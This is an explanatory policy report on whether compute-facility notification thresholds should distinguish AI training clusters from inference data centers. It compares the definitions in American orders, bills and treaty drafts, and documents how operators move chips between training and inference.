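# Should notification thresholds for AI facilities distinguish training clusters from inference data centers?

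## What a notification threshold is and how training differs from inference

A notification threshold is the size or computing performance above which the builder or operator of an AI facility must tell a government or treaty body about it. These facilities are data centers that hold chips designed for AI, often many thousands, along with the power, cooling and networking the chips need. They can be used for training or inference. Training changes a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference, also called serving, runs a finished model to produce outputs, such as answers to customers' questions. Many proposals for governing advanced AI focus on training because large training runs produce the most capable new models. That raises the question of whether the same threshold should apply to a site meant only for inference. This is hard to answer because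 the same chips and buildings can be used for both.

Notification alone is a fairly modest duty. The operator reports the site, which gives an authority information and time, and carries on unless another rule stops it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that goes further. Governments would have to give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips and then wait for the treaty's technical body to approve the move.

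### What an authority can do with early notice

The US Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Department of Commerce, proposed one version of the procedure in the Federal Register (2024). Each quarter, companies would have reported any large computing cluster they planned to acquire or develop within the next six months. The bureau would then have sent them questions, including about physical security, cybersecurity and the results of safety tests. Companies would have had 30 days to answer, and seven days to answer any follow-up questions. The proposed rule was based on Executive Order 14110, which a later order revoked in January 2025 (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026).

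Early notice also lets inspectors prepare. The longest experience of this comes from nuclear safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Under the agreements that most states have signed, a state must submit preliminary design information as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility, according to the IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Nuclear Reactors*. The agency uses the drawings to decide where to measure material, where to put cameras, and how to check the finished building against its design. Its inspectors may photograph a reactor's concrete forms before builders pour the concrete. The agency estimates that safeguards can cost as little as 0.1% of a plant's capital cost when designers allow for them from the start, and considerably more when they do not. The comparison with AI is limited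 because a computation leaves no stock of material to weigh, although inspectors can count chips much as they count fuel assemblies.

How much warning a notification gives depends on how fast companies build. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry through satellite images and permits, reports in its dataset *AI data centers* that the largest AI sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. If companies had to report six months before operation, much of the construction would probably be finished by the time the authority was notified. If they had to report when they decided to build, as in the nuclear case, the authority would have far more time.

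Notice of a planned site comes before anything runs there, so the authority has no network traffic or workload records to examine. It has building plans, the operator's account of what the site is for, and perhaps chip orders and a power contract. All of these can change. Epoch AI's *Methodology* says that sites shrink, expand, speed up and slow down after the permits are in, and gives the example of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, where work on the second phase paused in January 2025. It adds that even a well-studied data center may have unknown users, because AI companies' deals to rent computing power are often secret. A rule that separates training sites from inference sites therefore has to rely on something an official can find in a plan. Methods that classify workloads by monitoring the chips can help only once the site is running.

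### How training works

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short pieces of words. Training repeats one cycle a great many times. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of text and predicts the tokens that come next, and the software measures how wrong the predictions were. In the backward pass, the software works back through the model to calculate a gradient, which is a measure of how a small change in each parameter would raise or lower the error. It then adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

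One copy of a large model would take far too long to get through the data, so developers run many copies side by side and give each a different share. This creates a need to communicate. As Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, explain, each copy calculates its own gradient and then exchanges it with the others, so that all of them can make the same update. In symbols, with N copies, parameters θ, a step size η and a gradient gᵢ from copy i, the simplest form of the update is

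θ_new = θ_old − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

No copy can complete this calculation alone, because the sum includes every other copy's gradient. Each gradient holds one number per parameter, so for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, it is about 1.3 terabytes at every step.

Training includes more than pre-training, the long first run that creates a model. Scher and colleagues count any process that optimises a model's parameters, including fine-tuning, in which a developer adapts an existing model with further data. They exclude prompting because giving a model new instructions or documents doesn't change its parameters. The Bureau of Industry and Security defined training more loosely, as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power", without mentioning parameters.

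### How inference works, and what a pod is

Inference needs only the forward pass, so it computes no gradients and doesn't update the model's weights. The model takes in tokens and produces a new one, which the software feeds back in to get the next, until the answer is complete. A company with many customers runs many copies of its model, but a copy answering one customer needs nothing from a copy answering another, so the operator could put them in different cities. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that traffic between copies is several orders of magnitude lower than in large-scale training.

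Within a single copy of a model, chips exchange data constantly in both training and inference, because the largest models do not fit on one chip and operators split each copy across dozens of chips or even a few hundred. That is one reason to build pods, which are groups of chips that share a fast interconnect (the network that carries data between AI chips) and have slower links to chips outside the group. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of a pod of 128 chips with very fast links to one another and an outside connection with enough bandwidth to carry tokens but not gradients. Such a pod could serve a large model well but could not efficiently join other pods in a training run. Fast links within a pod are therefore weak evidence of what a site is for, and the links between pods are more informative.

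Reinforcement learning blurs the distinction between training and inference. The model generates many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the software adjusts the model's parameters to favour the attempts that scored well. Most of the computation is therefore inference, with a small amount of gradient-based training, but the whole process counts as training because it changes the model.

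### Units and conversions

Rules and proposals measure AI hardware in several units, including FLOP and FLOP/s, which are easy to confuse. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point, and a total in FLOP measures the work a computation took. FLOP/s is the number of such operations a machine can do per second. A limit on a training run is naturally a total in FLOP. A planned facility has not done any work yet, so a threshold for facilities has to use speed or a proxy for it, such as power.

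The total computation a site completes depends on its speed and how long it runs. The US proposal would have required reports on clusters at 10^20 FLOP/s and on training runs at 10^26 FLOP. A cluster capable of 10^20 FLOP/s that runs at half its rated speed completes 10^26 FLOP in about 23 days. Scher and colleagues calculate that a small cluster of 16 Nvidia H100 chips would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

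The H100 has become the usual yardstick. One H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one such chip, 989 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, where each number takes up 16 binary digits. To get from chips to electricity, Epoch AI's *Estimation* multiplies a chip's rated power by 1.82, to cover the other equipment in the servers and the network, and then by the ratio of a site's total power to the power of its computing equipment. That ratio averaged 1.14 at specialised AI sites in 2023, the rest going mainly to cooling. Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 watts, a figure that Lynx Cortex takes from the company's datasheet. The chain for a site of 10^20 FLOP/s then runs as follows:

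- 10^20 FLOP/s ÷ (9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip) ≈ 101,000 H100s
- 700 W × 1.82 × 1.14 ≈ 1.45 kW of facility power per H100
- 101,000 × 1.45 kW ≈ 147 MW

The result depends on how one counts operations. An H100 does about twice as many per second in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, and Epoch AI believes most of the largest training runs now use 8-bit. Counted that way, about 50,500 chips and 73 MW would reach 10^20 FLOP/s. Datasheets often double the chip's speed again by assuming sparsity, a shortcut that skips some multiplications and that most workloads cannot use. A threshold in FLOP/s that doesn't specify the number format could be wrong by a factor of two, or of four if someone also uses the sparse figure. Multiplying the speed by the number of bits removes most of the problem, since an H100's 989 teraFLOP/s × 16 bits and 1,979 teraFLOP/s × 8 bits are almost the same. Scher and colleagues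 give that product, which they call total processing performance, alongside their definition of the H100-equivalent.

Power is a rougher measure. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) equates 10 MW with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 1 kW each, while the calculation above gives 1.45 kW. For Nvidia's newer GB200 systems, Epoch AI puts a site's peak power at 2.44 times that of the chips alone, compared with 2.07 in the calculation above. Newer chips also do more computation per watt. According to Epoch AI, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis has 946 MW of computing equipment and the equivalent of 1.11 million H100s, while Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has more power, 1,037 MW, but only 818,000 H100-equivalents. The Indiana site would therefore rank higher under a threshold in megawatts but lower under one in FLOP/s. If efficiency keeps improving by 26%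 a year, as Epoch AI assumes for future sites, a fixed limit in megawatts will allow twice as much computing power after three years.

Interconnect bandwidth is measured in gigabits per second (Gbit/s). One gigabit per second is 125 megabytes per second, so a single 100 Gbit/s link would take almost two minutes to carry the 1.3-terabyte gradient of DeepSeek-R1.

### Two ways to be wrong

Any threshold can miss a site that is later used to train the kind of model the authority wants to know about, or burden a site that is never used that way. Lowering the threshold reduces the first error but increases the second.

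How much harm either error does depends on the threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected its high threshold to cover at most 15 well-resourced companies and to take 5,000 hours a year in total. At that level, even an unnecessary notification is a small burden for the company that files it. The burden grows as the threshold falls because there are more sites and actors to deal with, a point Koopmanschap and Barten make about enforcement generally. Scher and colleagues set their monitoring threshold at 16 H100-equivalents, roughly $500,000 worth of chips in 2025. They wanted it high enough to spare hobbyists and low enough that nobody could easily assemble a prohibited training run from many small clusters. They concede that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find.

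Misses are harder to assess because they need not come from one big site. Scher and Thiergart warn that several facilities of perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together, and that a state trying to evade an agreement would have good reason to work that way. Each site might fall well below a threshold that looks strict for a single building. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* questions more basic assumptions behind thresholds for training runs, namely that someone can measure or report the computation reliably, that the cut-off separates risky systems from safer ones, and that it will stay useful as the field advances. Measurement is easier for a facility, since chips can be counted, but separating risky sites from safe ones is harder because a site's speed doesn't show whether it will train models or serve them.

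### Three candidate answers

One answer is a use-neutral threshold, which depends on what a site could do rather than what its operator intends. An operator planning a site with 100,000 H100s would have to notify the authority regardless of whether it meant to train models there or run a chatbot. Koopmanschap and Barten start from a principle of this kind, that any capacity large enough to violate an agreement should come under control. The authority does not have to predict what operators will do, but it will also receive notifications from operators who only ever serve models.

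Another option is to set different thresholds by declared use, which is the operator's statement of whether the site will train models, serve them, or both. For example, a government might ask training sites to notify at 10,000 H100-equivalents and inference sites only at 100,000. It could add a change-of-use notice, which operators would have to file before a site declared for one use begins the other. Separate thresholds spare inference operators some paperwork as long as their declarations remain accurate.

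The remaining answer sets different thresholds by physical features, such as the bandwidth between pods or the number of chips in one connected cluster. Scher and Thiergart follow this logic when they propose to exclude facilities that cannot support a large training run and to check the others. A site with 100,000 chips in isolated pods might then face a higher threshold than one with the same chips on a single fast network. The operator's intentions no longer matter under such a rule, and its accuracy depends on whether large-scale training needs the chosen feature.

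## How existing rules and proposals define the facilities they cover

Most of the rules and treaties drafted so far set a minimum computing speed, and several add a condition on the network. Their definitions usually mention training too. Inference sites are exempt if a rule covers machines that *will* train models rather than all machines that *could*.

### One formula in three American texts

Three American texts from 2023 and 2024 define a computing cluster in nearly the same way. The earliest, President Biden's Executive Order 14110, was published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It required the Commerce Department to collect reports from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster", and it set technical conditions that applied until the department wrote its own.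 The department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed new conditions in the Federal Register in September 2024. The third text is SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large AI models that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that month. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, has the bill's full text under *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024).

| Clause | Executive Order 14110 | Proposed Commerce rule | SB 1047 |
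|---|---|---|---|
| Location | "physically co-located in a single datacenter" | No condition | No condition |
| Network | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s | Over 100 Gbit/s |
| Theoretical maximum speed | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20, "without sparsity" | At least 10^20 |
| Mention of training | "for training AI" | "for AI training" | "can be used for training artificial intelligence" |
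| Duty | Report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power | Notify each quarter, then answer questions | Check customers who use enough computing power to train a large model |

All three definitions cover machines connected "transitively" by fast links. If machine A is linked to B, and B to C, then A and C belong to the same cluster even without a direct link. None specifies whether the figure in Gbit/s applies to a single cable, a single machine or the network as a whole. Whether any such figure separates training from inference depends on how training uses a network.

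The bureau widened the order's definition by dropping the requirement of a single data center, and narrowed it by raising the network figure. The law firm Mayer Brown (2024) pointed out the higher network figure to its clients. The bureau invited comments on the new conditions but gave no reason for either change.

The proposed rule did make the speed easier to calculate. Executive Order 14110 did not specify whether to count sparsity, a shortcut that doubles the chip speeds listed on datasheets. Someone who used the highest figure on the H100's datasheet, for 8-bit arithmetic with sparsity, could have concluded that about 25,000 chips reached the threshold. The proposed rule excluded sparsity. It also specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, so an operator could not halve its total by counting them as one. However, it did not specify the number format,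 so the threshold could still mean either about 101,000 H100s or half that number.

### Who would have reported, and what became of the rule

The proposed rule applied to US citizens and permanent residents, organizations formed under US law, and anyone located in the country. It included the foreign branches of American companies, so a cluster that one of them built abroad could have counted too. Notices were due on the 15th of January, April, July and October. Mayer Brown warned that companies that failed to report could be fined up to $10,000 and that individuals could face up to a year in prison.

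The bureau's estimate ranged from zero to 15 companies, so it thought that possibly no company exceeded the thresholds at the time. The largest sites have since grown well beyond them. By Epoch AI's count, Colossus 2 has about 11 times the H100-equivalents needed to reach the 16-bit threshold, and Amazon's New Carlisle site has about eight times. The bureau planned to update the conditions as the technology advanced, which could have limited the number of companies that had to file.

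The executive order covered anyone who possessed a large cluster, whereas the proposed rule covered "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" one. Those are events, and an operator that moves an existing cluster from inference to training doesn't acquire anything. The bureau's explanation of the rule suggests that a company would have kept filing every quarter for as long as it met the requirements, but the regulation itself is less clear. SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, asked whether companies would have to keep reporting clusters in continuous use. CCIA (2024), which represents computer and internet companies, also found the duty unclear for clusters already reported, and proposed that operators simply affirm that such clusters were still running. A separate clause required notice of any training run above 10^26 operations, so the bureau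 would have learned of a converted site if it began a run that large, but a smaller run could have gone unreported.

Most of the industry's objections concerned paperwork. CCIA and SIIA each calculated that the bureau's estimate of the reporting burden came to about 333 hours a year per company, and said the real burden would be much higher. Both wanted reports once or twice a year, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted them once a year. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, instead recommended extra reports between the quarterly ones in case of sudden breakthroughs.

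CCIA came closest to raising the distinction between training and inference. It complained that the definition of "training" was unclear and asked the bureau to list the kinds of activity that companies would not have to report. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024) opposed any threshold based on computing power and preferred thresholds based on model performance. Performance thresholds might work for models, but they can't be applied to a planned building, which has no performance to test. Neither these two organizations nor SIIA discussed the 300 Gbit/s figure or asked for an exemption for inference clusters. So few companies were above the threshold that operators may have had little reason to dispute exactly where it was set.

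AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) lists the rule as a proposal that was neither enacted nor finalized. The revocation of Executive Order 14110 in January 2025 removed the instruction behind it. The bureau had planned to use its power to demand information under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which the revocation did not change.

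### Whether "for AI training" refers to purpose or measurement

The words "for AI training" come straight after the figure for speed and can be read in two ways. If they describe the cluster's purpose, the rule covers only clusters that will be used for training, so a cluster that only serves models is exempt at any size. If they specify which speed to count, the rule covers any cluster that could reach the stated speed when training a model, even if it never trains one.

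The grammar favors the measurement reading. In both the order and the proposed rule, the phrase is part of the description of the cluster's theoretical maximum, which is a property of the hardware. A cluster used only for inference has the same theoretical maximum for training as an identical cluster used to train models.

The structure of Executive Order 14110 supports the same reading. The order required companies developing "dual-use foundation models", its term for large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, to report on their training, security and tests. Separately, it required any company, individual or organization with a large cluster to report the cluster's location and computing power, but not its use. In explaining its proposal, the bureau said that cluster owners would also have the developers' duties "to the extent that" they were developing such models,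 which implies that some owners would not be developing them.

A passage of the order about foreign customers of American cloud companies also suggests that "for training AI" does not refer to a cluster's purpose. The passage repeats the whole cluster definition, including that phrase, to describe the machines on which a customer trains a model. Since the passage already specifies that training takes place, the phrase would be redundant if it referred to purpose.

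The bureau's stated aims also fit this. It wanted to know how many companies were developing these models, how many planned to, and how many "have the computing hardware necessary to develop" them. An inference company with a very large cluster and no plans to train belongs only in the last group. The purpose reading would exclude it, leaving the bureau with an incomplete count of the country's capacity.

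One argument for the purpose reading is that lawyers generally assume every phrase in a rule has some effect. A chip multiplies numbers equally fast whether it is training a model or running one, so "for AI training" might seem to have no effect unless it limits the rule to training sites. But the phrase can affect the measurement of a cluster's speed. Some newer chips are fastest in 4-bit arithmetic, which developers use mostly for inference. Counting only the speed available for training would exclude the 4-bit figures and could halve a cluster's official total.

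In practice, the bureau also focused on developers. In January 2024 it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop dual-use foundation models. Most of the follow-up questions in the proposed rule concerned training, model weights and safety tests, so a company that only hosted other people's models would have had little to answer. This focus doesn't change the definition of a cluster, however. The Center for Data Innovation read that definition broadly, describing it as covering clusters "capable of running these models", which would include inference sites.

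The measurement reading is better on this evidence. But the bureau never ruled on the point, so an operator of an inference site could have adopted the purpose reading in good faith and filed nothing. The bureau would then have had no notice to help it check whether the site was used only for inference. A future drafter could avoid the problem by adding words such as "whether or not the operator intends to train models".

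### Two definitions based on capability

California's SB 1047 used clearer wording. It covered a cluster that "can be used for training artificial intelligence", and a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis repeats the definition. An inference data center whose machines could also train AI would have met this definition.

The bill required the operator to check any customer who used enough computing power to train a "covered model", even if the customer planned to use it for something else. A covered model was one that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. The operator had to record the customer's identity and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. It had to keep records for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request, but it did not have to notify anyone that the cluster existed. The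 operator also needed the ability to shut down resources that a customer was using "to train or operate models", so the bill's controls extended to inference.

President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), on January 14, 2025. It directed the Defense and Energy departments to look for federal land that companies could lease for large AI sites. Two of its definitions would be useful in a notification rule. An "AI data center" is one "used primarily with respect to developing or operating AI", which covers both training and inference. A "frontier AI data center" is an AI data center "capable of being used to develop, within a reasonable time frame," a model that roughly matches or surpasses the state of the art.

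The frontier definition has no number, so nobody would need to revise it as chips improve, but an operator would find it hard to apply. An official would have to decide what counts as a reasonable time and how much computing power the best models need. The order also allows a comparison by either the model's performance or the computing resources behind it, and these can give very different results when a developer finds a way to train a good model with much less computing power. That vagueness matters less in choosing land to lease than it would in deciding whether a company had broken the law by not reporting.

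### Treaty drafts and their speed limits

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues covers far smaller facilities. Its threshold is 16 H100-equivalents, about 6,300 times lower than 10^20 operations per second. A facility is covered if it exceeds the threshold in either speed or memory. The memory limit is 1,280 gigabytes, the total for 16 H100s. Ten chips with the H100's speed but 140 gigabytes each would be covered because their combined memory is 1,400 gigabytes, even though they are under the speed limit. Scher and colleagues added the memory test to make it harder to spread a prohibited training run across several small sets of chips.

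The treaty's network test also differs from the American ones. It counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the total bandwidth between separate machines exceeds 25 Gbit/s, or if they are networked to work on tasks together. A slow network takes a site outside the American definitions, but the treaty counts chips in one building together however slow their links are. Scher and colleagues give the example of three servers in the same building with eight H100s each. They chose 25 Gbit/s partly to spare hobbyists, since internet connections outside data centers are slower.

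The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would cover a site regardless of its current use. Monitoring would apply to chips above the threshold if they "could be configured for training or running AIs". Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each government would have to submit a register of its clusters, listing the location, type and number of the chips and the connections between them. It would have to update the register at least every 90 days. Use would matter only after registration, when inspectors would first determine whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. The treaty would prohibit very large training runs but allow people to keep using current models.

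This combination fits the treaty's aim of keeping prohibited training runs off unmonitored chips. An unreported inference cluster undermines that aim as much as an unreported training cluster does, because its owner could later use it for training.

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements, only three of which limit computing speed. One is the treaty by Scher and colleagues. The other two are *A Narrow Path*, a policy plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues (2025), and a proposal by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI. *A Narrow Path* would require a license for clusters from 10^17 FLOP/s (about 100 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic) and prohibit those above 10^19 (about 10,100 H100s). Koopmanschap and Barten list Aguirre's limits as 10^18 FLOP/s for regulation (about 1,010 H100s) and 10^20 for prohibition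 (about 101,000 H100s).

In the *Appendixes* to Keep the Future Human, Aguirre distinguishes inference from training, which this comparison does not. The 10^20 FLOP/s limit is for inference, while training has a limit of 10^27 FLOP in total. The units differ because a training run ends, so one can add up its operations, whereas a company may keep a model running indefinitely. The 10^18 level applies to any cluster with high-speed connections that can reach it, whatever its use. The chips in such a cluster would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to continue computing.

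It is unclear how the inference limit would apply to a commercial site. Aguirre defines the rate as the computation used to produce the next output divided by the time between outputs. For one model running steadily, he says this is roughly the speed of the whole cluster running it. But a site that serves millions of customers would usually run many copies of its model, each on a small share of the chips. If each copy counts separately, even a very large site could stay well under 10^20 FLOP/s, whereas counting them together would cap the size of inference sites.

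Dividing each limit on training by the corresponding limit on speed shows how much time an authority would have:

- Commerce Department: 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days
- Aguirre: 10^27 ÷ 10^20 = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days
- Miotti and colleagues: 10^27 ÷ 10^19 = 10^8 seconds, or just over three years

These figures are minimums, because they assume the chips run at their full rated speed. A cluster just below Miotti and colleagues' limit would take years to complete a prohibited run, giving inspectors a long time to find it. The American threshold had a more modest aim, and the bureau would have relied on the separate duty to report the training run.

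### Developer laws and export rules since 2025

Some later American measures regulate developers or chip exports rather than sites. According to a California Assembly analysis, SB 53, the 2025 successor to SB 1047, requires developers to report certain incidents and protects employees who raise concerns. Those duties depend on the models a company develops, so a company that only rents out chips would not have them.

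Export policy has set rules based on both total computing capacity and training. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, capped the number of advanced chips that most countries could buy. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, the caps could rise if providers met security standards and agreed to strict reporting. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. At the same time, according to the law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2025), the department issued a policy statement on chips and other goods used to train AI.

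A later draft again set tiers for export licenses by planned computing capacity, including one for shipments of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. The department withdrew that draft in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). A facility's builder could report planned capacity before construction without having to predict how customers will use the chips.

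None of these laws, bills and drafts sets different size thresholds for training and inference facilities. Aguirre's proposal comes closest, but its training limit applies to the run, not the site.

### Four sites under the different texts

An example makes the differences easier to see. Suppose that a company plans four sites, all with H100s and 400 Gbit/s connections between machines, and that each counts as a single data center. Two have 120,000 chips, one for training and the other for inference. Another has 60,000 chips for training, and the last has 5,000 for inference. Multiplying the number of chips by 989 trillion gives these speeds in 16-bit arithmetic, which double in 8-bit:

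- 120,000 chips: 1.19 × 10^20 FLOP/s
- 60,000 chips: 5.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s
- 5,000 chips: 4.9 × 10^18 FLOP/s

| Text | 120,000, training | 120,000, inference | 60,000, training | 5,000, inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 and the proposed Commerce rule | Covered | Covered on the measurement reading only | Covered in 8-bit only | Not covered |
| SB 1047 | Covered | Covered | Covered in 8-bit only | Not covered |
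| Executive Order 14141, "frontier AI data center" | Covered | Covered | Probably covered | Arguable |
| Scher and colleagues | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Miotti and colleagues | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited | License needed |
| Aguirre | Extra verification | Extra verification, perhaps prohibited | Extra verification | Extra verification |

The two large campuses have identical machines, so the definitions distinguish them only if "for AI training" is read as referring to a facility's purpose. If their networks ran at 200 Gbit/s, the proposed Commerce rule would not cover either campus, but Executive Order 14110 and SB 1047 still would. If each campus were spread over several buildings, whether Executive Order 14110 covered it would also depend on whether the buildings counted as a single data center.

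The 5,000-chip site has about a twentieth of the chips needed to reach the American threshold in 16-bit arithmetic, and more than 300 times as many as the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would allow to operate unmonitored. Whether Executive Order 14141 covers the site is uncertain, because the answer depends on how much training computation is taken as the standard. Scher and colleagues describe DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, as near the state of the art in August 2025. Running at half their rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic, 5,000 H100s could do that much computation in about a week, but they would need almost eight months for a 10^26 FLOP run.

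Whether the 60,000-chip site must report under the three American texts with a 10^20 threshold depends on the number format. Multiplying speed by the number of bits, as Scher and colleagues do, gives the site the same score in either format, about 9.5 × 10^20. But a drafter who adopted this measure would still have to convert the 10^20 threshold. It becomes 1.6 × 10^21 if converted from 16-bit arithmetic, which would exempt the site, or 8 × 10^20 if converted from 8-bit, which would require the company to report it.

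## How chips and sites move between training and inference

The operator of the two 120,000-chip campuses in that example could swap their uses without buying any hardware. Companies already make changes like this. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek switched servers from serving customers to research every night, and in 2026 Anthropic began serving customers from a site in Memphis that xAI had used for training. Switching is harder when a site lacks a fast network between its pods. Some newer chips are designed for either training or inference, although they can usually do the other kind of work less efficiently.

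### What has to change

Most of the change is in software. To move chips from inference to training, the operator stops sending them customers' requests, loads a training program and starts from a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of a partly trained model. To move them back, the operator saves a new checkpoint and loads the finished model. Moving back to inference is more urgent. According to *ModelLess* (2026), which describes a system for sharing chips between models, training jobs usually tolerate minutes of interruption because they save their progress between steps. A service with live users has to be back within seconds, and may hold requests that cannot be rerun. These figures describe how long each kind of work can be interrupted, and converting a whole site could take longer.

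The training program also needs more memory. A server answering questions stores each parameter once, in one or two bytes. A common training method also stores the gradient, a more precise copy of the parameter and two running averages that steady the updates, for a total of about 16 bytes. For a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, the difference is large:

- Inference in 8-bit arithmetic: 671 billion × 1 byte = 671 GB, or at least nine H100s with 80 GB each
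- Training: 671 billion × 16 bytes ≈ 10.7 TB, or at least 135 H100s

The operator therefore has to spread each copy of the model over many more chips, but software can do this if the chips are already connected.

Training also needs a dataset and somewhere to save checkpoints. Text datasets are fairly small. Fifteen trillion tokens at about four bytes each come to 60 TB, which a single 100 Gbit/s link could carry in 80 minutes. Saving a 10.7 TB checkpoint over the same link would take about 14 minutes. Images and video take up far more space. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) describes storage at Google that feeds datasets of a hundred petabytes to its chips. Carrying that much over one 100 Gbit/s link would take three months, so a site built only for serving might need better storage before it could train on video.

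The network is the part most likely to need physical work. If the links between pods are slow, an operator would have to install more switches and cables before using the pods together in a conventional training run. An operator that installed this equipment during construction would not need to add it later.

Power and cooling matter less for switching between training and inference, because a site that can run its chips at full load can do so for either. But training makes thousands of chips pause and resume together at each step, so the site's power draw can swing sharply, while the draw from independent customer requests tends to even out. An operator that converts an inference site to training may need batteries or power-smoothing software to protect its equipment and the local grid.

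### Chips that change jobs every day

According to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025, in translation), the company used all its nodes to serve customers during the day, when demand was high, and moved some to research and training at night. Each node had eight H800s, Nvidia's version of the H100 for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips. In the 24 hours to noon on February 28, 2025, the inference service used 278 nodes (2,224 chips) at its peak and 226.75 nodes (1,814 chips) on average. If the peak was the whole fleet, about 410 chips, or 18%, were free for other work on average, and more than that at night.

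DeepSeek could use the same hardware for training and inference. It served its models in the same number formats that it used in training, with 8-bit arithmetic for most of the multiplication. It trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025). At the peak, it had slightly more chips than that serving customers. Each group's computing power was only about 2% of the American threshold of 10^20 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, but well over 100 times the limit in the treaty by Scher and colleagues.

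Lending chips in this way predates today's chatbots. *Aryl* (2022) describes a scheduler, a program that assigns jobs to chips, for a company with separate clusters for training and inference. The inference cluster had idle chips whenever traffic was low, while training jobs waited in long queues. The scheduler lent the idle servers to training and took them back when traffic rose. The two clusters had different chips, which limited lending because most training jobs specified a particular type and only up to 21% could run on any. A company that uses the same chips for both, as DeepSeek did, avoids this problem. *ModelLess* lends chips in smaller units, one running copy of a model at a time, and can take them back within seconds.

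Larger companies describe similar flexibility in less detail. On its earnings call for the first quarter of its 2026 fiscal year, Microsoft said it was building a "fungible fleet" for every stage of AI work, from pre-training to inference. Companies have reason to tell investors that expensive assets are flexible, so this is weaker evidence than DeepSeek's node counts. Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, went further in an interview transcribed in Sozai's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, saying that Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia interchangeably for developing models, for its own staff and for customers, and can change the allocation "on a relatively short time horizon". The company also reserves a minimum amount of computing power for model development, even when that makes it harder to serve customers.

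To get this flexibility, Anthropic wrote its own compilers, the programs that translate software into instructions for a chip, and software that assigns each job to suitable hardware. In its filing for a stock market listing, the company said the job-assignment software took "years of significant investment", according to Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. A company with less engineering talent, or with only one kind of work to do, might take much longer to switch.

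Contracts can also keep a developer from moving chips between uses. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run some of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models for their own customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that the developer may not control the chips used for this and so may be unable to move them to research. It estimates that these chips made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's computing power in 2025. The cloud company that owns the chips could still reassign them when its commitments allow.

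### From training Grok to serving Claude

The largest documented conversion is Colossus 1, the Memphis site where Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, trained its Grok models. In May 2026, Anthropic announced in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that it would take over all the site's capacity within the month, more than 300 megawatts and 220,000 Nvidia chips. It intended to use this capacity to give paying subscribers more access to its Claude models. In a post quoted in Willison (2026), *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, Musk wrote that training had already moved to the newer Colossus 2. The month includes the time needed to hand the site over to a new customer, so it is best read as an upper limit on how long the technical work took.

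The change did not require redefining the site. In a press release quoted in 512 Pixels' *Anthropic Taking Over All Capacity of xAI's First Memphis Data Center*, xAI described Colossus as suitable for training, fine-tuning, inference and other heavy computing. If an operator had given an authority that description, it would have been accurate both before and after the change.

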